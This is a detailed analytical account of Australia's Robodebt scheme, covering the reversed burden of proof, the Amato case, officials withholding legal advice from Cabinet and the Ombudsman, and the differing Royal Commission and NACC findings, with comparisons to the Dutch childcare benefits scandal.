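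The division's earlier rulings support the same conclusion. In February 2017 the office argued that a parent who paid a single monthly bill late lost her benefit for the whole year. The division rejected this reading partly because the consequence would be disproportionate. Eight months earlier, it had held that proportionality did not apply when a parent was €296 short. It had also created the five-year limit on reclaims, although the Awir contained no such limit.

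The office could have questioned its own interpretation before a court made it do so. In 2013 some of its officials concluded that withdrawing a year's benefit over the smallest shortfall was disproportionate, but their plan to handle such cases differently was never carried out. Years of favourable judgments then gave the office a further reason not to act. After the April 2019 ruling, officials advised against looking for a way under the Childcare Act to award the CAF 11 parents their benefit after all, arguing that legislation and case law left very little scope for it.

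That December, the finance minister introduced proportional settlement by decree. Its text in the Staatscourant refers to the room the office had within existing law. Parliament later added a hardship clause and an express proportionality requirement to the Awir.

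## How citizens came to have to disprove the debt

Once an agency had questioned a payment, the outcome depended largely on who could produce records. The formal burden of proof falls on the party that loses if neither side produces evidence, and the practical burden falls on the party that has to obtain the records. Before Robodebt, DHS carried the formal burden and shared the practical one, because its officers could order an employer to hand over payroll records. Robodebt moved both burdens to the recipient. Dutch law already required parents to show their childcare costs, and the Benefits office made this harder by often not telling them which proof it wanted.

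### The letter in Australia

Under the OCI, DHS sent the first letter to the person's account on myGov, the government's online portal, or to her last known address. It enclosed the tax office's figures and gave her 21 days to go online and "confirm" her employment income. DHS warned that if she did not, it would update her details using those figures.

Glenn found these early letters deficient in many ways. DHS left out the compliance team's phone number and did not explain that people could ask for more time or for an officer's help. It did not make clear that using the tax office's figures could increase their debt. DHS also did not clearly explain in the online system that it would average their income, or that this might be inaccurate.

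The word "confirm" made matters worse because the yearly figure was often correct. Mr S, the casual security guard whose debt later fell to zero, accepted the figure online because it was correct, and DHS treated his answer as agreement to a calculation he did not know about.

Even people who suspected that their income was being averaged could fail to stop it. Ms D had payslips, a diary of her hours and her tax return, but she could not work out how to enter her fortnightly earnings. As she understood the questions, the system wanted her to confirm only her employers and her yearly totals. She asked for a reassessment online, and said that a text message arrived at 2 am the next day saying the decision stood. DHS replied, correctly, that it would have used a breakdown of her earnings if she had entered one, but she had been trying to do that.

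If a person did not go online within 14 days, the OCI sent a reminder. If they also missed the reminder's deadline, it averaged their wages and issued any debt. Ms G had set up her myGov account only for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, but DHS sent its letters there. She said she learned of a debt of $2,914.20 a few days before giving birth, and could not start dealing with it until five weeks later because her baby was ill in hospital. By then DHS had automatically passed the debt to a collection agency. Once she supplied payslips, the debt fell to $610.07.

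### Payslips from six years earlier

DHS told Glenn that it had substantially reduced the need for documents, because the OCI accepted many figures without proof. But people still had to enter the figures, and few can recall what they earned in a given fortnight six years ago, so even those who did not have to send payslips generally needed to find them.

When the OCI began, DHS's website advised people to keep employment records for only six months. The tax office required people with simple tax affairs to keep theirs for two years. But DHS was asking about wages from as far back as 2010–11, so someone who had followed both agencies' advice could easily have nothing left. DHS later changed its website to tell people to keep their records indefinitely.

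Employers often couldn't help either. Some had closed or replaced their payroll systems, and some had paid in cash. Others were businesses owned by the person's former partner, who was sometimes violent. DHS had always accepted bank statements when nothing better was available, but several people told Glenn that its staff had insisted on payslips. Banks could also charge for old statements.

Some people never had exact earnings figures to report. The Senate Community Affairs Committee's *Accountability and justice* (2022), part of which *Robodebt* (2022) reproduces, quotes a youth worker who was paid at three rates and never knew when the next shift would come. Centrelink told this person to guess each fortnight's earnings and later raised a large debt against the worker.

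### What happened to Ms H

Ms H left her job in November 2010, but her employer reported wages for the whole year. Centrelink wrote to her on 30 September 2016. She did not respond, and DHS sent her a debt notice for $5,874.53.

On 3 November she declared online that she had left the job, and uploaded bank statements and her employment contract. Centrelink also asked her for payslips and a separation certificate, in which an employer confirms that a job has ended. She tried but could get neither, because the business had changed hands several times. On 23 November a compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked there all year. The next day DHS mistakenly wrote to tell her that the review was complete and she didn't need to do anything more.

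A debt collector demanded the full amount on 2 December. When she phoned Centrelink six days later, staff sent her back to the website to provide the bank statements she had uploaded five weeks earlier. On 13 December, by her account, an officer told her there was nothing she could do without payslips and a certificate. When she asked whether Centrelink could contact the employer, the officer said that this was her responsibility and that she should complain to the tax office about the employer's figures.

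DHS reduced the debt to zero on 18 January 2017, after a manual reassessment. According to a document on her record, Centrelink had contacted the employer on 6 December 2010 and confirmed that she stopped working there on 26 November. DHS had therefore spent more than two months asking her to prove something it had already verified.

Glenn thought it was unreasonable and unfair to expect people to collect evidence that was several years old or that they had no means of getting. He noted that the OCI had shifted complex fact-finding from the department to the individual. He also suggested that DHS reconsider who should bear the risk when a debt was based on incomplete information. Glenn treated this question, which concerns the formal burden of proof, as one for DHS to settle when designing the system, but lawyers later argued that parliament had already settled it.

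The February 2017 changes mostly eased the practical burden. DHS began using registered post and gave people 28 days to respond after they received the letter. It added a calculator that estimated gross pay from the take-home pay on a bank statement. DHS also told Glenn that it would not start recovering money until it was satisfied that the person knew about the debt and the right to appeal. Someone who did not respond could still end up with a debt based on averaged income.

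### Whether silence can prove a debt

Under the Social Security Act, an overpayment exists only if the person was not entitled to the money. Brumby-Rendell argued that an official must therefore have a rational basis for finding a debt before demanding payment. Without that basis, the recipient has nothing to disprove and owes nothing, even if she stays silent. On this reading, DHS had reversed the burden of proof without parliament's authority.

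Terry Carney, a law professor at the University of Sydney, had made this argument before the case reached court. He had sat on the tribunal that reviews social security decisions, and the department did not follow some of the tribunal's rulings against averaging. He argued that the agency had to prove the debt. People's failure to answer a letter did not prove that they owed money, because they might have moved house, misunderstood the letter or thought that their earlier reports had settled the matter.

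*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) lists the reversed burden of proof among the reasons the scheme was unlawful. Another was that DHS had not applied the correct standard of proof, which is how sure a decision-maker has to be. The two are connected because DHS needed an amount for each person. Even if most people who ignored the letters had owed something, their silence would not have shown how much any of them owed.

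The government held that an agency may decide on the best information it has. Glenn accepted a version of this in 2017, writing that officials decide on the best available information and can make a new decision if more arrives. The OCI worked the same way, with no limit on the number of reassessments. In 2018, DHS instructed its officers that if two attempts to phone a person failed, they should treat the averaged calculation as accurate enough to conclude that the person owed a debt.

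Agencies do constantly have to decide on imperfect evidence, and a rule that no reply means no debt would reward people who knowingly underreported their wages and ignored the letter. But the best information available may still be too weak to support a decision. DHS also had access to better information, in people's own fortnightly reports and in records it could legally require from their employers and banks. It could have used those powers when people didn't reply, as it had done before 2015.

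The promise of a new decision helped only people who knew about the first decision and could find the evidence to change it. In the meantime the debt stood, and DHS could collect it.

### The Amato case

Deanna Amato's case tested this position after DHS had made its 2017 improvements. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) records that officers handled her file, used registered post and tried to phone her.

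Amato worked for Well Baked Cafe during the 2011–12 financial year. She began studying full-time in February 2012 and later received Austudy for 4 April to 26 June. Centrelink paid her $2,882.20 based on the earnings she reported for each fortnight. She stopped receiving benefits in July 2014 and moved house that October. Because she was no longer receiving benefits, she did not have to tell Centrelink her new address.

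DHS received her tax data in August 2017 and wrote to her old address on 19 September. Australia Post reported that it had delivered the letter. DHS sent another on 6 October, which came back four days later. This suggested that she had moved, but DHS sent the third letter to the same address, this time by ordinary post.

An officer phoned Amato on the morning of 27 February 2018 and left a message. At 10.49 the next morning an officer phoned again and left another message. At 11.42 an officer decided that she owed a debt. DHS averaged her yearly wages of $24,811 to $949.05 a fortnight and used this figure in place of the income she had reported.

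The resulting debt was $2,924.28, more than all the Austudy she had received. The officer had included a fortnight before her payments began. DHS added a penalty of $291.10 and demanded $3,215.38.

Amato knew nothing about this. On 3 September 2018 the government took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87 towards the debt, although DHS had told Glenn that it did not recover money from people who were unaware of their debts. Ten days later she updated her address online, but DHS did not resend any of its letters. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), it had sent eight to her old address. She found out about the debt in January 2019, when her accountant told her that the refund had gone.

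She phoned DHS in February. An officer checked the decision and removed the extra fortnight, but kept the averaged income. DHS now put the total at $2,754.82. In April she agreed to a payment plan and paid $60 under it. In June, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, she took the case to the Federal Court.

On 9 July DHS finally used its legal powers to ask her former employer and her bank for records. The employer replied within a week and the bank within two. The table shows how the alleged overpayment changed.

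| Date of calculation | Alleged overpayment | Penalty | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2018 | $2,924.28 | $291.10 | Yearly wages, averaged |
| March 2019 | $2,504.42 | $250.40 | The same, without the extra fortnight |
| August 2019 | $1.48 | None | Records from the employer and the bank |

The $1.48 was an overpayment in a single fortnight. In the same review, DHS found that it had underpaid her by $3.81 in another fortnight and by $482.83 in the one before her payments started. By its own figures, it had underpaid her by about $485 overall. DHS waived the $1.48 and repaid the $1,769.87 it had collected.

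DHS could easily have gathered the evidence itself. A letter to Amato's employer before February 2018 would probably have prevented the debt. Amato, by contrast, would have had to find six-year-old payslips for a dispute she had never heard of.

### What the consent orders settled

The refund did not end the case, because Amato still wanted the court to rule on whether DHS had acted lawfully. On 25 November 2019, shortly before the hearing, the government conceded that it had acted unlawfully when it raised the debt by averaging, added the penalty and took the tax refund. Two days later, Justice Jennifer Davies made orders that both sides had agreed to. The orders stated that the official had no evidence that Amato's income was the same every fortnight, so the conclusion that she owed a debt was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense" (quoted in Information Age, *Court finds robodebt unlawful*,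 2019). The government agreed to pay her $92 in interest and her legal costs.

The Amato orders were made by consent, so they have less authority than a judgment after a full hearing. Davies did not have to choose between competing arguments, and the orders directly concerned only Amato's debt. But the same flaw affected every debt that rested on averaged tax data alone, because DHS had the same kind of evidence for each of them. It had already stopped raising such debts the week before the orders. In 2021, the Federal Court's declaration in the class action extended the point beyond Amato's case.

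The government's three concessions did not mention the burden of proof, although Victoria Legal Aid had argued separately that reversing it was unlawful. The first concession still implies that Amato's silence could not make up for the missing evidence, because the government accepted that it had no proper basis for a debt even though she had not replied to any letter or phone call. Carney concluded in YourLifeChoices' *‘Robo-debts should be reversed’* that the government had to go back to proving people's income for each fortnight.

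The orders still allowed DHS to ask people about discrepancies or raise a debt based on proper records. Victoria Legal Aid warned people who had supplied payslips or bank statements that the outcome would probably not help them, because DHS might have had a valid basis for their debts.

### Proof without instructions in the Netherlands

Dutch parents had carried much of the formal burden of proof from the start, so no court ruling could return it to the Benefits office as one could in Australia. The law required a parent claiming money for childcare costs to supply the information the office needed to calculate her benefit. This was fair in principle, because she had signed the childcare contract and paid the bills, and was usually better placed than the office to show what she had spent.

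The office added to this burden when it acted on suspicion. A mother in the CAF 11 group lost her benefit although the office had not shown that anything was wrong with her own claim. She then had to clear herself of an accusation that nobody had properly explained.

Parents also had difficulty knowing what to send, because the office often did not tell them which document was missing. Suppose a parent sends 12 invoices but proof of only 11 payments. She can ask her bank for one statement if the office tells her that proof of the March payment is missing, but if it says only that her evidence is insufficient, she may send the same papers again and receive the same answer. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she could lose the whole year's benefit over that one payment.

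The table compares the steps in the two countries.

| Step | Australia, under the OCI in 2016 | The Netherlands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agency asked for | Confirmation of yearly wages | Proof of entitlement to childcare benefit |
| What it often left out | That it would average the wages, and whom to phone | What was wrong, and which document was missing |
| What the person needed | Earnings for each fortnight, up to six years back | Contracts, invoices and proof of payment for the whole year |
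| Time to respond | 21 days, with a reminder after 14 if the person had not gone online | About five weeks between the first letter and the end of payments in the CAF 11 example |
| Result of no reply | An averaged debt | Loss of the benefit, in thousands of cases without a reminder |

Sending the right papers did not always help, because the office lost some of the evidence parents sent and left some unread. Some parents it recorded as having sent nothing may therefore have replied.

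There were similar complaints in Australia. Ms M, who had been out of work for part of 2012–13, contacted Centrelink at least eight times about a $533.33 debt. She told Glenn that she had read out her payslip figures over the phone, and that an officer later said the department had lost everything she had provided. DHS had no record of either call. If an agency both keeps the file and decides whether the evidence is sufficient, a person whose documents go missing has to prove that she sent them and what they contained.

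### Getting hold of the file

Seeing her own file could help a parent disprove the debt, because it could show why the office had suspected her, which documents it had received and what officials thought was missing. But when the Tax Administration released files to a group of affected parents in December 2019, it had blacked out large parts of them, including some pages almost entirely.

Parents could not correct a mistake without seeing the officials' reasoning, though an agency can have good reasons to remove some information, such as details about other families or the name of someone who gave a tip. The disputed benefit years were also long past by then, so a mother who learned in 2019 which payment the office had questioned in 2014 might no longer have been able to get the record.

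The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later presumed discrimination and put the burden of disproving it on the Tax Administration, which had the records.

Australian recipients also had trouble getting explanations. People told the Senate Community Affairs Committee that Centrelink staff could not explain how a debt had arisen, and that a freedom-of-information request was often the only way to find out. In March 2019, a year after first demanding money from Amato, DHS sent her a schedule of her payments, the income she had reported and the averaged figure for each fortnight. Her lawyers later used it in court to show how DHS had calculated the debt.

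## Why Australia took four years to stop

DSS lawyers expressed doubts about averaging in their advice of November 2014, before Robodebt had a budget. Five years later, the minister announced that DHS would stop raising debts on averaged data alone. In between, recipients, DHS staff, a tribunal, consultants and outside lawyers also raised warnings, and most of these reached someone who could have acted on them.

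### The legal advice of 2014

In a June 2014 minute, the DHS staff who developed the idea wrote that legislation was not a barrier, because a section of the Social Security Act already allowed them to average income. The section allowed this only in specific circumstances. The Royal Commission called their reading a complete misunderstanding, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, the managers behind the proposal, were not lawyers.

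DHS described the idea to officials at DSS, which had the expertise, at informal meetings in October. Nobody took minutes, and the DSS officials reacted badly. DSS asked its own lawyers, who advised that a debt calculated by "annual smoothing" might not be consistent with the legislation. The wording was cautious, but when a DSS manager named Whitecross relayed the advice to his deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, in January 2015, she understood it as unequivocal. DHS also had reason to doubt the method's accuracy. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff had calculated manually.

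Government rules required DSS to share advice that mattered to another agency, but it did not give DHS its internal legal advice. SBS reported from the Royal Commission's hearings that DHS consulted lawyers three times in 2015 but never directly asked whether averaging was lawful. Brown, an official, testified that he saw no need to ask the Australian Government Solicitor as well because the internal advice was decisive and should have ended the proposal. However, an outside opinion addressed to both departments would have been much harder to overlook.

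DHS still learned what the advice had concluded, because in January 2015 DSS sent it a list of objections that included the legal one. Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager in charge of the work, passed the list to Britton with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". Ryman and Britton drafted a reply, which all three men later accepted did not sensibly answer the legal point. Withnell then removed the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning" from the draft briefing for the minister, along with the reference to the need for new legislation.

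After further comments from DSS, the version that Scott Morrison, the social services minister, signed on 20 February again included the need for legislation. A reader could still easily miss that averaging was the reason for it.

### The Cabinet submission

Five weeks later the need for legislation had disappeared again. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), Malisa Golightly, a DHS deputy secretary, told Wilson that Morrison wanted to do without legislation. Morrison denied expressing this preference, and the NACC believed him. It thought the idea more likely came from a general understanding among senior officials that the Senate might reject a bill. Wilson gave Golightly what she regarded as DSS's bottom line, that DHS could not change how it calculated income without legislation.

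DHS could have asked for legislation, or dropped averaging and recalculated the costs, but it did neither. On 27 February Withnell told two DSS officials that the revised proposal would not involve averaging, and he rewrote the draft to match. The final submission did not mention averaging and included an assurance to ministers that "there would be no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". But its costings were still based on DHS automatically averaging the wages of people who did not respond, as Withnell agreed under questioning.

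Withnell told the NACC that DHS had meant to return to the old rules, which allowed averaging only after a full manual investigation. That would mean DHS had asked Cabinet to approve recovering over a billion dollars under a plan it had neither designed nor costed. Kylie Kilgour, the deputy commissioner who led the investigation, called this "so fanciful as to be ridiculous" and concluded that Withnell was lying. She thought Golightly's demands had worn him down until he gave up insisting on integrity "in favour of a quieter life".

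Cabinet's procedures offered little protection. The measure was just part of one of the 51 social services proposals in that budget. The only question on the standard checklist was whether legislation was required. A minister could take a "no" to mean that lawyers had cleared the plan, or only that the government needed no new law to spend the money. The Royal Commission concluded that ministers who did not know the proposal's history were likely to be misled. Morrison knew part of that history, because he had signed a briefing that called for a change in the law. The Commission found that, by not asking why the change was no longer necessary, he allowed Cabinet to be misled.

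DSS had another chance to object in March 2016, when Britton showed its officials slides that disclosed the use of averaging. The Royal Commission found that Wilson and two colleagues attended, and rejected their evidence that before January 2017 they had not suspected averaging was being used. DHS began the full automated rollout six months after the meeting.

### The complaints of late 2016

Christian Porter, who had taken over as social services minister, was also acting human services minister when newspapers began reporting the complaints. He knew that the system averaged income and assumed it was lawful because Cabinet had approved it, although he did not know whether the Cabinet submission had mentioned averaging. The Royal Commission thought he should at least have told his department, which had the 2014 advice on file, to show him any legal advice it held.

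Alan Tudge, the human services minister, returned from leave in January 2017 and asked DHS for a lot of information, some of which was inaccurate. He improved the system's usability and restored a manual step before averaging. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had also objected to averaging itself and to making recipients disprove their debts. The Royal Commission found that Tudge did nothing about either objection. It accepted that he felt bound by the Cabinet decision, but thought he could still have investigated and gone to a more senior minister. By July he knew that two families had linked the scheme to a relative's suicide, but he did not order a full review.

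Meanwhile, Tudge answered individual recipients' complaints by using information about them in the media. The Royal Commission called this an abuse of his power. It was also likely to deter other people from speaking up. DHS's press staff repeated standard lines without checking whether they were true. On 25 January the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, told staff by email that DHS had not changed the way it assessed income, the same false assurance that officials had given Cabinet.

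The complaints prompted Mr Jackson, then acting head of DHS, to request legal advice on 6 January about averaging. Staff had been using the method on a large scale for 18 months, and DHS had never obtained advice on whether this was lawful. The Royal Commission found that Campbell ordered work on the request to stop because she was worried the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful.

DHS's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, knew by then that her lawyers had found only weak arguments for averaging. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission found that she never told DHS's executives this in writing or recommended independent advice, because she knew they did not want it. When an office that helps agencies follow the government's rules on legal services asked whether Robodebt raised a significant legal issue, Musolino said it did not, and nobody at the office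 recorded the conversation.

### How the Ombudsman's report came to protect the scheme

The Ombudsman's investigation in early 2017 was probably the best chance to end Robodebt before it reached a court. His office had told DSS that it would examine whether the scheme complied with legislation. On 16 January, three DSS officials who knew about the 2014 advice, including Wilson and Catherine Halbert, met his staff and did not mention it.

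Two days later, one of the three, Emma Kate McGuirk, asked Anne Pulford, a DSS lawyer who had helped write the old opinion, for a new one. Pulford now advised that DHS could use averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission found the new advice wrong, and thought Pulford had probably known this but had given in to pressure from McGuirk.

On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked DSS for its legal advice on averaging. Pulford told a colleague that the request covered both opinions and attached both to the draft reply. DSS sent only the favourable one. The Royal Commission found that Wilson had decided to withhold the other.

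This might have worked, but DHS had separately given the Ombudsman the briefing Morrison signed in 2015, which referred to legislative change. The Ombudsman's investigators asked DSS about it on 24 February. On 1 March DSS sent them both opinions, combined in one document, and said that DHS had adjusted its plans after DSS raised concerns. The Royal Commission called this explanation dishonest, because DHS had gone ahead with averaging. DSS also withheld the instructions its lawyers had received in 2014, which would have shown that the lawyers had been advising on essentially the same scheme.

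DHS withheld emails and other documents about the scheme's possible illegality from Louise Macleod, a senior official in the Ombudsman's office. After looking through them at the Royal Commission, she concluded that the department had not been "participating in good faith", The New Daily (2023) reported.

The deception does not fully excuse the Ombudsman's office. For a month before it published its report, the office had the 2014 advice, a contrary opinion written after its own investigation began, and a ministerial briefing that called for new legislation. Any of these was reason enough to get the legal question answered. The Ombudsman could refer the question to a tribunal or recommend that a department refer it. The Royal Commission found, in a passage quoted by The Canberra Times, that the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, took none of the available steps. He also left a draft passage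 about legality out of the final report.

The published report therefore contained no finding that averaging was unlawful. Glenn instead gave substantial weight to an assurance from the DSS secretary, Finn Pratt, that Robodebt operated in line with the legislation. Glenn also printed Pratt's letter as an appendix, so the departments could now quote their own assurance from a watchdog's report. Pratt did not know about the 2014 advice and had not asked whether his department held any legal advice.

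Glenn's statement that the debts were accurate on the information available to DHS was just as useful to them. It meant that the system calculated the debts correctly from that information, but a minister could quote it as a finding that people owed the money. Tudge used the report's language to deflect criticism, although he knew the report had not addressed the fundamental objections. His successor, Michael Keenan, received a briefing in early 2018 that attributed claims to the report that were not in it. DHS told him that the legal basis was "sound" and that the Ombudsman had endorsed the scheme's ability to determine debts accurately.

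The NACC's 2026 report repeats this misreading, stating that the Ombudsman "determined" that Robodebt met legislative and policy requirements. The evidence of the missing passage and the appended letter better fits the Royal Commission's account, which is that Glenn avoided the question and thereby gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy". The Commission concluded that his investigation had done more harm than good.

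In February 2017, DHS suspended averaging for people who had received a letter but had not started or completed their review. It lifted the suspension in August, four months after Glenn's report.

### Tribunal rulings that changed one case at a time

People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT). Several of its members overturned averaged debts in 2016 and 2017. The most important ruling came from Terry Carney on 8 March 2017, while the Ombudsman was still investigating. Carney held that averaged tax data was not sufficient evidence of a debt, and he directed DHS to recalculate the debt in that case from fortnightly pay records.

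A DHS lawyer reviewed the decision and found no legal error or grounds for appeal. The department had in effect accepted that Carney was right, but it applied his reasoning only to the person who had appealed. It argued that it could continue averaging because other tribunal members had decided differently. Members did disagree, and their decisions did not bind one another, but DHS was helping to keep them divided. Despite its duty as a government agency to help the tribunal reach the right decision, it did not tell members about the rulings against it or that it had chosen not to appeal them. The AAT did not publish decisions at this first level, so other appellants could not find them either.

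An appeal would have gone to the AAT's second level and become public. In 2018 DSS discontinued an appeal against another adverse ruling, after a government lawyer had noted that the case could expose the question of legality and undermine the "whole approach".

Elizabeth Bundy, the DHS official responsible for appeals, told the Royal Commission that she had not read Carney's 2017 decision. She said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 rulings the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily. But nobody needed to read them all, because her branch had already compiled a list of the relevant cases. She had sent it to Musolino that April, and again in May with the March ruling on it.

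The department kept hearing the same argument. In July 2017 Peter Hanks, a senior barrister, criticised the scheme's legality at a conference on administrative law. Musolino emailed Campbell a summary that evening, but neither sought outside advice. The following February, Musolino emailed Renée Leon, who had replaced Campbell as head of DHS, about another of Carney's rulings. Leon requested a copy and asked, "Did we make an error?" Musolino sent her the ruling in March and said no. When Leon pressed her in later meetings, Musolino replied that officials were entitled to rely on the best available evidence.

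### Two pieces of outside advice that nobody finished

In early 2017 Campbell hired consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to help with the scheme's operational problems. They worked until June and nearly finished a critical report. DHS never received it but still paid the rest of the fee. PwC partner Shane West testified that the department had said a visual presentation midway through the work was sufficient, an account that Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes said challenged credulity, according to The New Daily.

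The Royal Commission inferred that Campbell had stopped the report because it would embarrass her and the department. The NACC later demanded any record of an instruction to stop it, and PwC produced eight documents, none of which recorded one. This neither proves nor disproves the inference, because a conversation might leave no record. PwC had also focused mainly on how the system worked, so even a finished report might not have settled whether averaging was lawful.

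The second piece of advice did address the law. In April 2018 Carney set out his argument in a journal article, which alarmed some DSS staff, including Kristin Lumley, an assistant director who had doubted the scheme's legality since early 2017. Managers refused her request for outside legal advice, but a more senior official, Allyson Essex, approved a request in July. On 14 August the law firm Clayton Utz sent a draft concluding that the government could not use averaging in this way. Holmes thought the draft should have led DSS at least to consult the Solicitor-General immediately, The Canberra Times reported.

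DSS paid for the legal advice but left it in draft. Lumley prepared a chronology of all the legal advice and raised the matter again in December, but nobody briefed the minister. Essex said she had told two senior colleagues about the draft. Both denied it, and the Royal Commission believed them. Campbell was secretary of DSS by then, and the Commission suggested that Essex might have hesitated to raise the advice because it would be so awkward for Campbell. DHS continued to average people's income for 15 months after the draft arrived.

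### Masterton and the Solicitor-General

Madeleine Masterton filed her case in the Federal Court on 4 February 2019. Five days later DHS recalculated her debt. It then tried to avoid a ruling on averaging, as it later did in Amato's case. A department confident in its position would have had good reason to want a ruling, since a win would have ended years of argument.

The case also forced DHS to get legal advice from outside the department. On 27 March the Australian Government Solicitor advised in draft that Masterton had good prospects of winning, and suggested consulting senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, before deciding what to do about the whole scheme. DHS took five months to send the Solicitor-General its questions.

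During these weeks, the new Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, was also preparing a report on whether DHS had carried out Glenn's recommendations. His draft included a section on legality. Leon told him on 8 March that the legal position was "not uncertain", and that commenting on it might influence the court. He took the section out. The draft advice arrived that month, two days before Manthorpe sent her the embargoed final report, but she did not correct what she had told him. The Royal Commission called her statements misleading.

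Stuart Robert was the minister by then. The Royal Commission found that officials told him about the draft advice on 4 July, but that he continued to defend the debts in interviews, using statistics he knew could not be right. Robert said that Cabinet solidarity required ministers to defend government programmes. The Commission accepted that he had to support the policy in public, but not that he had to make false statements of fact.

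The Solicitor-General's opinion reached Leon on 24 September. She told Robert about it five weeks later, on 29 October, and DSS received it on 7 November. The next day Robert instructed her to stop using averaged tax data to raise debts. In Leon's account, she recommended an apology and he answered, "We will double down." The Royal Commission thought he had probably said this but meant that the government would find other ways to recover debts and would not admit a mistake.

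On 19 November, Robert announced the end of debts based solely on averaging, eight weeks after the opinion and almost eight months after the draft advice. The Commission did not accuse Leon of bad faith over the delay in passing on the opinion. It thought the delay might reflect a culture that predated her appointment, in which officials were reluctant to deliver bad news.

### What two inquiries found about the same six people

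The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter of its 2023 report. The NACC decided in April 2024 not to investigate. The NACC's Inspector then found that the head of the NACC had committed "officer misconduct" by mishandling a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the decision and concluded in February 2025 that all six referrals should be investigated. The NACC reported on 11 March 2026.

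| Person | Position at the time | Royal Commission, 2023 | NACC, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mark Withnell | General manager, DHS | Deliberately misled Cabinet in 2015 | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary, DSS | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
| Catherine Halbert | Senior DSS official | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
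| Annette Musolino | Chief counsel, DHS | Dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell | Secretary, DHS | Knowingly involved in misleading Cabinet; stopped legal advice and the PwC report in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison | Minister for social services | Allowed Cabinet to be misled; gave untrue evidence about averaging | No corrupt conduct |

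The inquiries' findings are closest on Wilson. In the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), Kilgour concluded that Wilson had left the 2014 advice out of the first response to the Ombudsman and then made misleading statements to the Ombudsman. Both inquiries found that Withnell had engaged in deliberate deception, but the NACC's corruption finding concerned what he told DSS, while the Royal Commission's public finding concerned Cabinet.

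The NACC decided only whether the other four people's conduct was corrupt, which in this investigation meant dishonesty, partiality or a breach of public trust. An official can fail to ask an obvious question or fail to pass on an inconvenient document without meeting that test. The NACC decides on the balance of probabilities, but it requires stronger evidence for more serious allegations.

Still, the Royal Commission and the NACC did differ on some points. The Royal Commission had called Musolino's and Campbell's conduct dishonest or deliberate, not merely weak, and the NACC would have had difficulty avoiding a finding of corruption if it had been satisfied of the same facts. The gap is smaller for Morrison, because in the sealed chapter the Royal Commission only raised for consideration whether he knew the submission was misleading or had dishonestly avoided asking. Canberra Daily's *Revealed*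 (2026) reports that the NACC held the departments responsible for his failure to see that their advice was misleading.

Morrison rejected the Royal Commission's findings in 2023 and later welcomed the NACC's report as clearing him of having misled Cabinet. The report clears him of doing so corruptly, but it leaves open whether a careful minister would have asked what had happened to the legislation Morrison had agreed to develop a month earlier.

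The NACC referred nobody for prosecution. It considered that the admissible evidence could not prove an offence by Withnell or Wilson beyond reasonable doubt, because key admissions they had made to NACC investigators could not be used in a criminal court. It also made no recommendations, saying the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's proposals for the budget process and for dealing with the Ombudsman. These included requiring Cabinet proposals to attach any legal advice about the need for legislation, and legally requiring departments to help the Ombudsman's investigations.

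*NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), by the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney, welcomed the two corruption findings but criticised the lack of public hearings and criminal referrals. The NACC had held its 35 days of hearings in private after deciding that the case did not meet the legal test for public ones. Its reasons for not prosecuting are sound if the admissions are inadmissible. Chaney's criticism of the private hearings is stronger, because the NACC relied partly on evidence heard in private to reach different conclusions from those of a public inquiry.

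Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek then announced in *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report* that the government was moving to publish the sealed chapter. Its release let readers compare the Royal Commission's full reasons for the referrals with the NACC's answers.

### Which explanation the evidence supports

Concealment is the best-proven explanation. In the preface to its report, reprinted by Tasmanian Times, the Royal Commission described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The NACC rejected part of this account but confirmed deception at two decisive moments, before Cabinet approved the scheme and when the Ombudsman investigated it. But concealment doesn't explain why officials wanted to hide the problem, or why so many warnings failed without anyone having to lie. DHS had Carney's ruling and DSS had the Clayton Utz draft, yet both departments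 continued the scheme.

The departments' lawyers contributed to this inaction. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) recounts the Royal Commission's criticism of both legal teams. Pulford's 2017 opinion and Musolino's assurances to Leon each gave officials a reason to continue. But managers did not act on the correct advice that lawyers inside and outside DSS gave in 2014 and 2018, so better legal advice alone would probably not have been enough to stop the scheme.

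Ministers' talk of welfare cheats made the complaints easier to dismiss. Morrison presented himself as a "welfare cop", and Tudge promised to crack down even though he knew fraud was a very small part of the problem. In June 2018 Keenan approved travel bans for people with unpaid debts and wrote, "We can go harder with this measure." This tough stance helps explain why ministers expected public support and fought their critics. It explains less about why officials removed the word "averaging" from a confidential submission.

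Some officials seem to have believed that DHS only used the system to ask people questions, and that a debt followed from a person's answer or failure to answer. McGuirk supported the plan in April 2015 provided that people could correct their income for each fortnight and averaging remained a last resort. DHS made a similar argument when it denied that its letters had a 20 per cent error rate. The belief was partly true for people who replied with payslips. Under later versions of the system, though, DHS used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of the debts it calculated between 2017–18 and 2019–20. The belief also cannot explain the conduct of Withnell, who knew from the start that DSS considered the method unlawful.

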